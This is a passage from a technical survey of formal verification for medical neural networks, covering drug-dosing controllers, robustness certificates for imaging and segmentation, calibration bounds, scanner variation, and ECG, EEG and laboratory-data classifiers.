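The last row of the table concerns how the drug enters the body. Sirman and colleagues modelled vancomycin as a drug that patients swallow, but the gut absorbs very little of it, and hospitals normally give it into a vein for severe infections. They reply that the method suits any oral drug, because only the constants change. They also say they chose the single-container model to keep the proof manageable, and that more accurate models of vancomycin exist. An infusion would need a different curve with an earlier and higher peak.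 The same induction should work for it, because the level can still only fall after the infusion ends, but the published proof does not cover infusions.

The input ranges also exclude some patients. A normal white cell count is often below 7.5 thousand, so a patient who recovers can leave the proved region, and a severe infection can push the count above 20 thousand. The simplest remedy is to replace such values with the nearest limit of the range before the network receives them. This would not affect the safety argument, which depends only on the drug level.

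Rocq accepts the verifier's answer as an axiom, which needs no proof. A bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could make the whole proof wrong without any warning from Rocq. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to have Vehicle pass on certificates that Rocq can check. Marabou can already produce such certificates.

They did not evaluate how well the network treats infections, because they wanted to demonstrate the method, not build the best controller. The proof can't replace that evaluation, since a network that always orders a negligible dose would satisfy the property but leave the infection untreated.

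A lower limit on the drug level would close this loophole, but it may conflict with the upper one. With the example's constants and doses every 12 hours, the level just before a dose can't exceed 9 mg/L if the peak is to stay under 20 mg/L. A clinician who wanted at least 10 mg/L at all times would need more frequent doses, because no network could meet both limits on a 12-hour schedule.

### Why the same argument is harder for insulin

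A similar rule for insulin would require current glucose, minus the full future effect of all the insulin still acting, to stay above 70 mg/dL. If only insulin lowered glucose, the same induction would prove that hypoglycaemia never occurs. At 180 mg/dL, with each unit lowering glucose by 32 mg/dL, the rule would allow at most 3.4 units of active insulin.

The first difficulty is that the effect of a unit of insulin varies widely. In the most sensitive person in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, each unit lowers glucose by 73 mg/dL, so 3.4 units would lower it by about 250 mg/dL. Exercise also lowers glucose without any insulin from the pump, whereas only a dose raises the vancomycin level.

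The rule would also forbid ordinary mealtime doses. Someone at 110 mg/dL who is about to eat could take no more than 1.25 units, although a meal of 60 grams of carbohydrate often needs several times that. A proof that permits the larger dose has to assume that the person will eat, so it doesn't cover someone who takes the insulin and then skips the meal.

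## Robustness certificates for medical image classifiers

A proof about a network that reads X-rays doesn't need a model of the patient's body, because the network doesn't deliver a drug. Nobody can define in pixels what pneumonia looks like, so researchers have mostly settled for proving local robustness, which means that the network's classification of a given image stays the same when no pixel changes by more than ε. They usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so ε = 2/255 lets each pixel change by up to two of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file.

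### The margin between two classes

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. A verifier looks for the smallest margin that any allowed image can produce. If that margin is positive, no allowed image can change the predicted class.

Take a toy X-ray classifier with a single layer and 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The margin of "pneumonia" over "normal" is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. The worst allowed image darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one. The margin then falls by

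ε × 784 × 0.05 = 39.2ε.

At ε = 2/255 the margin can fall by at most 0.31, so an X-ray with a margin of 0.5 is proved robust, while one with a margin of 0.2 has a counterexample. At ε = 4/255 the margin can fall by up to 0.61, and both X-rays have counterexamples. The maximum fall also grows with the number of pixels. With weights of the same size, the margin of a 512 × 512 X-ray could fall by about 103 at ε = 2/255.

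If a network gets 90 of 100 X-rays right and the verifier proves a positive margin for 60 of those, its certified accuracy is 60%. The other 30 may have counterexamples, or the verifier may have run out of time or computed bounds too loose to prove the margin.

Verivital's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for the verification tool NNV, uses a classifier that names the organ in a CT or MRI slice, with ε = 0.02, or about five grey levels. The script first runs the network on the original slice and on the darkest and lightest slices in the allowed set. It starts the slower verification computation only if all three answers are right, because one wrong answer already shows that the network misclassifies a slice in the set.

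### Exact proofs, certified training and random noise

The complete verifiers described in the first section are often too slow for images, because letting every pixel move leaves many neurons undecided.

Bound propagation, which includes the interval check from the toy dosing network, is much faster, but in a deep network its lower bound on the margin is often negative even for robust images. Certified training computes this bound during training and penalises the network when it is loose. The resulting network has tighter bounds but is usually less accurate.

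Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size because it only has to run it. The method adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it cannot change for any alteration of the image up to the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so a class that holds 75% of the cloud keeps its majority. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, the radius is 0.25 × 0.674 = 0.17.

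Randomized smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee. The software cannot compute exactly how often the network would choose the leading class under random noise, so it estimates this probability, p, from a sample at a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%, and abstains when the vote is too close. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so a hospital would have to run the whole vote for each patient.

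Unlike ε, the radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A radius of 0.17 allows one pixel to change by 43 grey levels if the others stay the same. If every pixel of a 512 × 512 X-ray changes equally, the limit is less than a tenth of a grey level per pixel.

Whatever the method, the share of images certified as robust can depend heavily on the random seed used in training. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. All ten were about 99.5% accurate. At ε = 0.007, just under two grey levels, the tool that won recent verification contests proved an average of 54.3% of 100 test images robust, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across seeds.

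They repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. Results varied less between seeds, but at ε = 0.0009, about a quarter of a grey level, the tool proved only 39.1% on average. Picking the best seed is legitimate for a proof, which concerns one particular network, but the seeds that did best on one half of the Mars images often did not do best on the other half. Neither dataset is medical, but nothing suggests that results on medical scans would be better, and a manufacturer who reports a certified percentage from a single training run leaves out this variation.

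### Certified explanations on thumbnail images

Some classifiers come with a heat map of the pixels that influenced the answer. A common kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the network's error measure. An attacker can move the highlighted area to an arbitrary part of the image by making changes invisible to the naked eye.

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, developed a way to prove that an attacker cannot alter an image to produce a chosen heat map. They pass intervals forwards through the network to bound its scores, then backwards to bound the gradient at every pixel, which takes about as long as four ordinary runs. They then calculate the heat map within these bounds that is closest to the attacker's target, a 5 × 5 patch in a corner of the image. If even that map is far from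 the target, no allowed change to the image can produce the target.

They tested this on 28 × 28 pixel images from MedMNIST, a collection of standardised medical images. The network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a layer of 100 neurons. The allowed change was ε = 0.025, or about six grey levels.

| Dataset | Image type | Loss of accuracy from certified training |
|---|---|---|
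| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | Skin conditions, in colour | 5% |
| BloodMNIST | Stained blood cells, in colour | 20% |

Only certified training gave useful certificates. On BloodMNIST, it raised the share of explanations that could be certified from 0 to 73%, but the network lost a fifth of its accuracy. More stable heat maps are unlikely to justify that loss in a clinic. Wicker and colleagues think better tuning could reduce the loss.

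The normally trained network on PneumoniaMNIST resisted the attacks well, but the method could not certify it because the gradient bounds were too wide. Over 100 test images, the gradient interval for a pixel had an average width of 10.2 in the normal network, 0.026 in a network trained for robust predictions, and about a hundredth of that in a network trained for robust explanations. The failed proof therefore left open whether the normal network was fragile.

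A stable heat map may still be a poor one. The training pushes the network towards being linear around each image, and a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, however badly it diagnoses. A map that avoids the corners of the image may also miss the diseased part of the lung.

A 512 × 512 clinical X-ray has 334 times as many pixels as these thumbnails, and the thin line that marks a small pneumothorax would probably disappear when the image is shrunk. The method doesn't handle pooling or batch normalisation, which many image networks use, and Wicker and colleagues could not scale it to large networks. They rejected MILP as infeasible for networks of the size they wanted, over half a million parameters.

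### Certificates for outlines of organs

Many medical networks do segmentation, labelling each pixel as, for example, lung or background. A robustness certificate then has to cover each pixel's label. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extended smoothing to this task and described its main statistical obstacle. Thousands of separate tests on one image produce false certificates by chance, so each test has to be stricter.

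Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopy images in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*. They ran the model on each image 100 times with fresh noise and certified a pixel only if they could show that its label had a probability above 0.75, with 99.9% confidence for the image as a whole. If they were testing only one pixel, 89 agreeing results out of 100 would be enough. A 512 × 512 X-ray has 262,144 pixels, and the strictest step of the correction for testing them all requires about 97.

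Ordinary segmentation networks perform poorly on noisy images. Laousy and colleagues therefore cleaned each noisy copy of an image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before segmenting it. The existing model they used was trained on everyday photographs and worked on medical images without retraining.

The table gives results for one of the three networks on 247 chest X-rays. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

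| Noise σ | Certified radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none (ordinary Dice) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The noise first erases small structures, such as nodules and hairline fractures, which are often what a radiologist is looking for. At a radius of 0.34, the certified score was 0.83 for skin lesions but 0.45 for the colonoscopy images. The score excludes pixels on which the model abstains, and these were mostly around the clavicles. Even the largest radius, 0.67, only covers a uniform change of a third of a grey level in every pixel of the X-ray.

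Three-dimensional scans are even harder to verify. Stuart and Duggirala (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, note that a scan of only 32 × 32 × 32 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) requires 32,768 classifications. They used reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every output the network could give for the allowed scans. Their method computes the convolutions exactly and approximates the ReLUs.

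In one study, researchers trained a network to outline kidneys and found that changing fewer than 3% of the input voxels could alter up to 20% of the segmentation. The method gives a lower and an upper estimate of the damage because the set of possible outputs it computes is larger than the true set. The researchers trained their own network because imaging teams often have scans from only 30 to 50 patients and train a new network for each dataset. The result is a warning about a widely used design, but the study didn't test any product on the market.

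Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report in *NNV3* that exact verification fails on high-dimensional segmentation. For large networks that outline lungs in X-rays, their tool instead draws random images from the allowed set and trains a simple stand-in for the network. It then measures the stand-in's errors on further random images and widens the stand-in's output range to cover nearly all of those errors.

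In a test on an object detector, 9,230 samples per property gave 99.9% confidence that a new random image produces an output inside the range at least 99.9% of the time. However, an attacker does not choose images at random, and the remaining 0.1% may include the image the attacker wants. For three-dimensional inputs, the same tool also offers sound proofs. Tumlin and colleagues tested these on four-frame videos of handwritten digits and proved 7 of 10 cases.

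### Certifying the confidence

A classifier can keep its answer under attack while its stated confidence changes, and clinicians may act on the confidence. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, set out to limit how badly calibrated a network can become. They sort its predictions into bins by confidence and, for each bin, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy. Their upper limit on that gap under attack has three terms:

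measured gap + √(ln(2/0.05) / 2m) + L·R.

The middle term allows for sampling error with m images in the bin. L is the steepest slope of the confidence at any image in the bin, and R is the radius of the allowed change. For a bin with 200 images, a measured gap of 0.03, a slope of 1 and R = 0.1, the limit is 0.03 + 0.096 + 0.1, or about 0.23. The network could then be right only 57% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

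The slope is a weak point because Fillioux and colleagues measure it at the original image, and the confidence may change faster a short distance away. L·R is therefore an estimate, not a proven maximum. Another weakness is that the formula does not account for the accuracy lost when a prediction has a confidence below 50% and another class overtakes it.

They tested the limit with R = 0.1 on 11 MedMNIST datasets, using three sizes of vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) and ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. On the eight datasets with similar training and test images, the limit held in 90 to 99% of the bins under five kinds of perturbation, while the limits from two simpler methods held in less than half. But for the two smaller transformers, the limit was on average 0.32 to 0.50 away from the measured gap, on a scale that runs to 1, so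 a clinician would learn little from it.

On three organ datasets whose test images differed from the training images, the limit for ResNet-18 held in only 23 to 57% of the bins. Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step, and their use of the word "certified" overstates what the method achieves.

### A change of scanner setting

If a verifier has proved a classifier robust at ε = 2/255 on an X-ray, the proof covers values from 198 to 202 for a pixel with a value of 200. A 10% increase in contrast that multiplies every pixel by 1.1 moves this pixel to 220, and one that stretches the values around middle grey moves it to 207. Either change is an ordinary difference between two scanner settings, and both lie outside the proof.

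The network may still give the right answer, but the certificate doesn't help predict whether it will. For example, two toy classifiers of the earlier kind can both have a margin of 0.5 on their X-ray. In the first, the weighted sum of the pixels is 0.5 and the constant is 0. In the second, the sum is 6.5 and the constant is −6. They have the same certificate at ε = 2/255, because it depends only on the margin and the sizes of the weights. If every pixel becomes 10% darker, the first margin falls to 0.45, but the second falls to 5.85 − 6 = −0.15 and the diagnosis flips.

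Raising ε to 20/255 would include the contrast change, but it would also include images in which neighbouring pixel values shift by 20 levels in opposite directions, which no scanner produces. The margin in the toy example could then fall by 3.1, and almost no images would be certified.

A better property describes only realistic changes. For example, a contrast change multiplies every pixel of a fixed image by the same factor, 1 + t, where t lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Each changed pixel is a linear function of t, so an engineer can add the change to the network as a first layer whose only input is t. The verifier then searches along a line instead of through a 784-dimensional box.

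MRI scanners cause a more complicated version of this, a smooth variation in brightness across the image called a bias field. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, from a team at Imperial College London and the Technical University of Munich, encodes it as network operations in the same way. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a contest that included such problems. Each problem had only 16 inputs, although the network had 363,000 parameters, and the brightness could vary by ε = 0.06. The images were small everyday photographs rather than scans.

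Certified training can use the same encoding. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, found that plain intervals give very loose bounds for these perturbations, presumably because they don't capture how the pixels change together. Tracking the shared inputs raised certified robustness by up to 31% and also improved accuracy.

The Verivital tutorial uses a simpler method for scans. It computes the lowest and highest value each pixel can take under a bias field or a gamma correction (a brightness change that raises each value to a power), then lets each pixel vary independently between them. With powers from 0.9 to 1.1, a middle-grey pixel may take any value from 119 to 137. A proof over this set covers every real gamma correction in that range, but the proof may fail because of a speckled image that no display would show.

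*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared robustness to per-pixel changes with robustness to haze in networks that read speed-limit signs. It modelled haze as a uniform veil mixed into the picture. On one sign, two networks failed at the same per-pixel change of 0.002, but one withstood haze at a level of 0.45 and the other only 0.23. On another sign, the network with the smaller per-pixel limit withstood more haze. A hospital that chose between two products by their certified ε could therefore pick the one that performs worse on images from its own equipment.

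The formal proofs covered only the two smallest networks and 30 images. For those cases, simple testing at increasing levels of haze gave the same results as the verifier. Paterson and colleagues checked contrast and blur only by testing.

Rotation and blur are harder to encode. When an image rotates, each new pixel mixes several old ones in proportions that depend on the sine and cosine of the angle, so its value is not a linear function of the angle. The same problem arises with a blur whose width varies. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) includes both, but tests them by generating altered images. It also simulates faults specific to each kind of scan, such as streaks from metal in CT, ghosting in MRI, acoustic shadows in ultrasound and uneven staining of tissue slides. Someone would have to define each fault as a set of inputs before a verifier could handle it. *Generative Neural Network Verification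 in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Johnson, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) outlines a Vanderbilt project that aims to develop such specifications for medical images and to infer some of them automatically.

### Tampering or ordinary variation

Supporters of worst-case robustness point out that attacks on medical networks are easy to make. Laousy and colleagues cite work in which altered chest X-rays fooled both networks and people, and defences that stopped the known attacks but failed against stronger ones. A proof covers all attacks within its radius, including those nobody has invented yet. Searching for the worst case also exposes weaknesses that a test set misses, as it did with the kidney network.

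Critics reply that the worst case almost never happens by accident. In the toy X-ray classifier, if each of the 784 pixels moves up or down by 2/255 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the margin typically shifts by about 0.01. The worst case shifts it by 0.31, 28 times as much, and requires every pixel to move in its harmful direction.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) measures how often a network stays correct when images are changed at random according to a realistic distribution. The study used PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. A ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the clean images correctly. The figure was 62.8% under random brightness changes in one direction and 76.8% in the other, 66.0% when the image was out of focus, and 40.2% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 did better on clean images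 but hardly better under motion blur, at 40.7%.

These numbers come from sampling, so they guarantee nothing about images outside the sample. They also depend on how severe a blur the testers chose, and a blur that a pathologist would barely notice on a full slide may destroy the detail in a thumbnail. But losing up to 50 points to an ordinary fault is a more urgent problem for a hospital than a counterexample that only an optimiser can find.

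The case for worrying about tampering is weaker. The evidence comes from laboratories, and none of these studies reports an attack on a classifier in a hospital. Someone who can alter an image on its way to the classifier could probably replace the whole image or change the written report. Digital signatures on image files would guard against alteration in transit, whatever network the hospital uses.

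Neither approach covers a move to a new hospital. Stuart and Duggirala cite a pneumonia detector that may do significantly worse on X-rays from a hospital other than the one where it was trained. Scanners, processing, diagnostic routines and patients can all differ between hospitals, and no value of ε or list of blurs describes those differences. The poor results of Fillioux and colleagues on the three organ datasets show that a guarantee can fail when the new images no longer resemble the old ones.

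## Verification of heart, brain and laboratory-data classifiers

An X-ray of 512 × 512 pixels gives a classifier 262,144 inputs, one heartbeat on an electrocardiogram about 320, and a set of laboratory results a few dozen. Fewer inputs make proofs easier. The toy X-ray classifier's margin could fall by up to 39.2ε, but with 320 inputs instead of 784 it could fall by only 16ε.

The networks can also be small, and some have to be because they run on a patch or an implant. *Convolutional-Recurrent Neural Networks on Low-Power Wearable Platforms for Cardiac Arrhythmia Detection* (2020) describes a network that stores its weights and activations as 8-bit integers so that it fits on a wearable device's microcontroller.

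| Task | Inputs | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Type of leukaemia from gene activity | 6 | 20 hidden neurons |
| Sepsis treatment from clinical measurements | 47 | four layers of 512 neurons |
| Abnormal heartbeat, one person's network | 320 | 3 filters, then 40 neurons |
| Seizure, one person's network | 2,048 | 3 filters, 5 filters, then 40 neurons |
| Heart condition from a whole recording | 270,336 | four convolution blocks |

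The last network, from *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Liang, 2021), takes eight leads of up to 33,792 values each, which is more inputs than the X-ray classifier has. The advantage of signals therefore holds only for short stretches. Depth can also remove this advantage. *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rajpurkar, Hannun and colleagues, 2017) found that a 34-layer heart-rhythm network was better than the average cardiologist.

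### A leukaemia classifier with five genes

In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) checked a network that distinguishes two types of acute leukaemia, lymphoblastic and myeloid. The training data had 7,129 gene measurements for each of only 38 patients, so the team kept the five most informative genes. The network classified all 38 training cases and 32 of 34 test cases correctly.

To verify it, they used the model checker nuXmv, a program that searches all the states a system can reach. They let each input rise or fall by a whole number of percent, up to a limit. Starting from a large limit, they lowered it until, at 11%, the checker found no combination of changes that altered a correct answer.

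The result covers only whole-number percentage changes, so it does not apply to a change such as 10.5%. With 23 settings for each of five genes, there are about 6.4 million combinations per patient, few enough to run the network on every one. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) would also cover fractional changes, and a network with 20 hidden neurons would need only about 20 binary variables.

Percentages are more practical than grey levels because a laboratory knows how much its measurements vary when repeated and can compare that variation with the 11% limit. This limit comes from the patient, out of 32, whose classification was easiest to change. Some of the other patients' classifications stayed the same under changes of 50%.

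In the counterexamples at higher limits, patients with one type of leukaemia were more likely to be misclassified, and about 70% of the training cases had the other type. Naseer and colleagues attribute this to the unbalanced training data, which is plausible, though they did not collect every counterexample. The small test set is a bigger limitation. The network classified 32 of 34 patients correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy of about 80% to 99%, and proofs about those patients do not narrow that interval.

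### Sepsis treatment on a finite list of patients

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a network that chooses one of five levels of each treatment at every step, giving 25 possible combinations.

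The network's 2,048 hidden neurons could be difficult for a complete verifier to handle, but Gross did not need one because the patient model has only 717 states. These are a starting point and 716 clusters of similar patients, built from about 17,000 intensive-care records. The software runs the network on the average patient of each cluster, records the treatment it chooses and looks up the model's probabilities for what happens next. A model checker then computes the exact probability of survival in this model.

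In Gross's simplified example, treatment A in the first state leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. From the second state the patient survives with probability 0.8. Treatment A therefore gives a survival probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Treatment B leads to the second state with probability 0.4 and otherwise to death, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

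In the full model, survival stays between 63.3% and 87.51% however treatments are chosen. The network reached 87.51%, which is unsurprising because Gross first trained it to copy the optimal policy, which the model checker had already computed. During further training, a filter replaced any choice that was not optimal.

Removing one input at a time and recomputing survival showed that the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours mattered most. A second method ranked this input first in 93.4% of states. The network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, a possibility that the survival figure alone would not have revealed.

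The results do not cover patients who differ from the 716 averages, and the network might choose another treatment for them. The probabilities reflect care between 2001 and 2012, and the benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice.

### Networks rebuilt to be easier to verify

Signals have too many inputs for verifiers to list every case, so they must rely on bounds, which loosen from layer to layer. In *VNN*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) changed the networks to keep the bounds tight. They tested the method on handwritten digits, heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database, and seizures in the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp.

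Suppose a neuron computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ from two neighbouring readings that are almost always equal. When they are equal, the sum is x₁, so the weights 1 and 0 would give the same result. But if each reading can change by ε, the original sum can shift by 5ε and the simpler one by only ε. The method searches for such simpler weights.

It starts from a trained network and a validation set, which is a set of recordings kept back from training. For one layer at a time, a linear program finds the weights and biases with the smallest total absolute size, which sets many of them to zero. For every validation recording, the new weights must meet three conditions:

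- Every neuron that was on stays on, and every neuron that was off stays off.
- No neuron in the layer changes its value by more than a set tolerance.
- The network gives the same answer as before, if required by a safety margin.

The first condition keeps the problem linear, because a ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches. The program finishes one layer, fixes its weights and moves to the next.

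These conditions protect accuracy only on the validation recordings. In the example, the two versions of the neuron give different results whenever x₁ and x₂ differ. The validation sets were also small. In the seizure data, patients had 252 samples on average, and a fifth of each patient's samples went into validation. That is about 50 for the average patient and about nine for the patient with the fewest.

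| | Seizures | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| Personal networks, one per patient | 23 | 14 |
| Accuracy before | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy after | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| Largest ε tested | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Largest gain in verified samples, ERAN | 9 times | 34 times |
| Largest gain in verified samples, SafeDeep | 24 times | 30 times |

ERAN and SafeDeep are incomplete verifiers. The gains are ratios, so a large gain can come from a very low starting point. The largest gain on the digits was 76-fold, for a network with five layers of 100 neurons at ε = 0.03. ERAN verified 1 of the 200 test images (0.5%) before the change and 76 (38%) after it. For a smaller network with two layers of 50 neurons, the verified share rose from 22.5% to 75.5% at the same ε. Verification also took less time, in one case 35 seconds per image instead of 106.

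An incomplete verifier can't show whether the new networks are more robust or just easier to prove robust, so Baninajjar and colleagues used the complete verifier Marabou on the smaller digit network. They ran 1,800 queries, one for each of the nine wrong digits on each of 200 images, with a limit of 600 seconds per query.

| Marabou's answer | Original network | Rebuilt network |
|---|---|---|
| Proved robust | 41 | 1,237 |
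| Counterexample found | 805 | 275 |
| Out of time | 954 | 288 |

The rebuilt network was provably robust on 269 questions for which the original had a counterexample, and the reverse never happened. Rebuilding therefore made the network itself more robust. Although the network has only 100 hidden neurons, Marabou ran out of time on more than half of the questions about the original. On larger digit networks, it timed out in over 75% of cases. The best current tools are faster, but small networks can still be hard to verify.

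Deleting the smallest weights, the usual way to shrink a network, worked less well than the team's own method. On the seizure task, it removed 40 to 50% of the weights and kept accuracy at 84.1%. When it removed as many weights as the team's method had, accuracy fell to 68.4%.

### When a compressed network replaces the original

Engineers often test a large network and then put a smaller version of it in the device. They may prune the large network by deleting weights, quantise it by storing the weights with fewer bits, or distil it by training a smaller network to imitate it. The compressed version can make mistakes that the original does not.

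Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2025), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, look for a proof that the compressed network is right wherever the original is right, for every input within ε of a test recording. Their method feeds the same input to both networks and computes a lower bound on

margin of the compressed network − margin of the original.

If the bound is not negative, the compressed network's margin is always at least as large as the original's, so the compressed network is right whenever the original is.

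The proof can succeed even if neither network is robust. Suppose one reading changes by d, with d between −0.1 and 0.1. The original's margin is 0.5 + 6d, and the compressed network's is 0.6 + 6.5d. Both margins become negative near d = −0.1, so both networks have counterexamples. But the compressed network's margin exceeds the original's by 0.1 + 0.5d, which is always at least 0.05, so the proof succeeds. Checking the networks separately would fail because it would compare the compressed network's lowest margin, −0.05, with the original's highest, 1.1, although these occur at opposite ends of the range.

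The test is stricter than it needs to be. A compressed network whose scores were exactly half the original's would always give the same answer, but it would fail the test because its margins are smaller. Baninajjar and colleagues point out that the test could instead search only the inputs that the original network classifies correctly and check that the compressed network's margin stays positive there.

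They tried the method on the same personal networks, with ε up to 0.002 for seizures and 0.4 for heartbeats. A device maker needs proof that the compressed network is right wherever the original is. For the pruned and quantised networks, they could more often prove the reverse. Distilled networks did better on heartbeats, where the useful direction was proved more often, but not on seizures. The rebuilt networks from the earlier paper were about even with their originals. Proofs in both directions became rarer as ε grew, either because the networks really diverged or because the bounds became too loose.

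For a microcontroller that rounds activations to 8 bits, like the wearable arrhythmia detector, the constraints would also need to include a rounding error.

### What ε means on a signal

Ma and Liang scaled their heart recordings to a maximum value of 1. In the MIT-BIH data, they found that heartbeats became hardly recognisable to the eye when worst-case noise exceeded ε = 0.1. If Baninajjar and colleagues used the same scale, a proof at ε = 0.2 covers signals that a cardiologist could not read, for which no particular answer is correct.

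One of Ma and Liang's networks labelled a normal heartbeat as ventricular at a noise level of 0.01. The tallest peak of a heartbeat is often about 1 millivolt, so this noise would be about 10 microvolts (µV).

EEG signals are weaker than ECG signals. *RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) lists faults that a seizure detector should withstand and gives sizes for many of them. The table converts some of these sizes to a scale where 1 is 200 µV, so ε = 0.01 is 2 µV. The conversion assumes a typical root-mean-square amplitude of 40 µV and a sensor range of −200 to 200 µV.

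| Disturbance | Size | On the scale of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding by a 10-bit sensor | up to 0.2 µV | 0.001 |
| Rounding by a 5-bit sensor | up to 6.3 µV | 0.03 |
| Hum from the mains supply | 4 to 40 µV | 0.02 to 0.2 |
| Poor contact between electrode and scalp | 25 to 200 µV | 0.125 to 1 |

Only the first lies within the largest ε that Baninajjar and colleagues tested on seizures. A disconnected electrode is worse than any of these because their networks read the voltage between two pairs of electrodes, F7–T7 and F8–T8, so losing one electrode can change half of the inputs at once. The electrodes that Mohammadi and Zarei switch off in their tests include T7 and T8.

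Raising ε to 1 would make every proof fail, so it is better to describe the fault itself, as with contrast in images. Slow drift of a known shape adds the same wave to every recording, multiplied by one unknown amplitude, so a verifier could search over that amplitude instead of 2,048 separate readings.

As with X-rays, random noise does far less harm than worst-case noise. Ma and Liang scored networks by combining their accuracy on clean heartbeats with their average accuracy at noise levels up to 0.1, which tests robustness but does not prove it. An ordinary convolutional network scored 93.5% with random noise and 43.6% with noise chosen by an attack algorithm. Their proposed training method raised the score under attack to 88.6% and slightly lowered the score with random noise, to 92.9%.

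A certificate can also be correct but too loose to prove robustness. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) studied networks that recognise imagined movements from EEG. The certificate limited the movement of a network's output to L·ε, where L is a limit on the network's steepest slope and ε is the size of the input change. This bound held for all nine people tested, yet an attack at ε = 0.25 reduced the accuracy of one network, EEGNet, by 25.7%. If L is 1,000, the bound allows the output to move by 250, while the margin between two classes may be 0.5. The bound holds for any network if L is valid, but it proves robustness only when the permitted movement is too small to close the margin.

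### Sentences that ask for medical advice

Words cannot be changed by small amounts, such as 1%, so the two sentence classifiers in the verification contest work on embeddings. One of them classifies medical questions that people ask chatbots. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate language model computes from a sentence, and sentences with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. The verifier checks the classifier over a region of embeddings.

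Researchers first chose a small ball around one sentence as the region to verify. *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (2022) reports proofs only up to a radius of 0.001, while the closest sentences in the data were about 0.05 apart, so a proved region was unlikely to contain any sentence except the original.

The contest uses boxes instead. *NLP Verification* (2024) explains that a box runs from the smallest to the largest value of each number in the embeddings of a group of sentences. If two paraphrases of a request for advice have the embeddings (0.1, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.2), the box around them also contains (0.8, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.2), which may belong to harmless sentences or to no sentence at all. *ANTONIO* (2023) reports that verifiers fail on unrefined boxes. Its example is a two-layer network that recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot, and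 which was right 93% of the time on average. Shrinking a box until it contains no sentence from the other class helps, as does drawing several smaller boxes.

Tools solve such problems fast enough that computing time is not the obstacle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that tools typically took between 1 and 25 seconds, and Ladner and colleagues list times well under a second for 2026. The 662 counterexamples in that year's contest are harder to interpret. Each is a point in a box that the network misclassifies, but there may be no sentence that produces that point. Proofs cover only the boxes, and a new way of asking for advice may fall outside all of them.

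### A patient the network has not met

A robustness certificate around one person's heartbeat does not cover another person's normal rhythm, which may look quite different. The usual classification counts beats with left bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical conduction, as normal. These beats are wide, as are extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. A network trained on few patients with the block could label all of such a patient's beats as ventricular, and a robustness proof would not reveal the mistake.

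Baninajjar and colleagues avoid the problem by training a separate network for each person, but that requires labelled data from the person first. They trained each heartbeat network on three quarters of the patient's 400 to 1,800 samples and included only people with at least two kinds of beat. They could not train such a network for someone whose abnormal beats had never been recorded. They also measured accuracy on the same people, so the figures do not predict performance on other people. Mohammadi and Zarei instead test seizure detectors on people whose recordings were not used in training.

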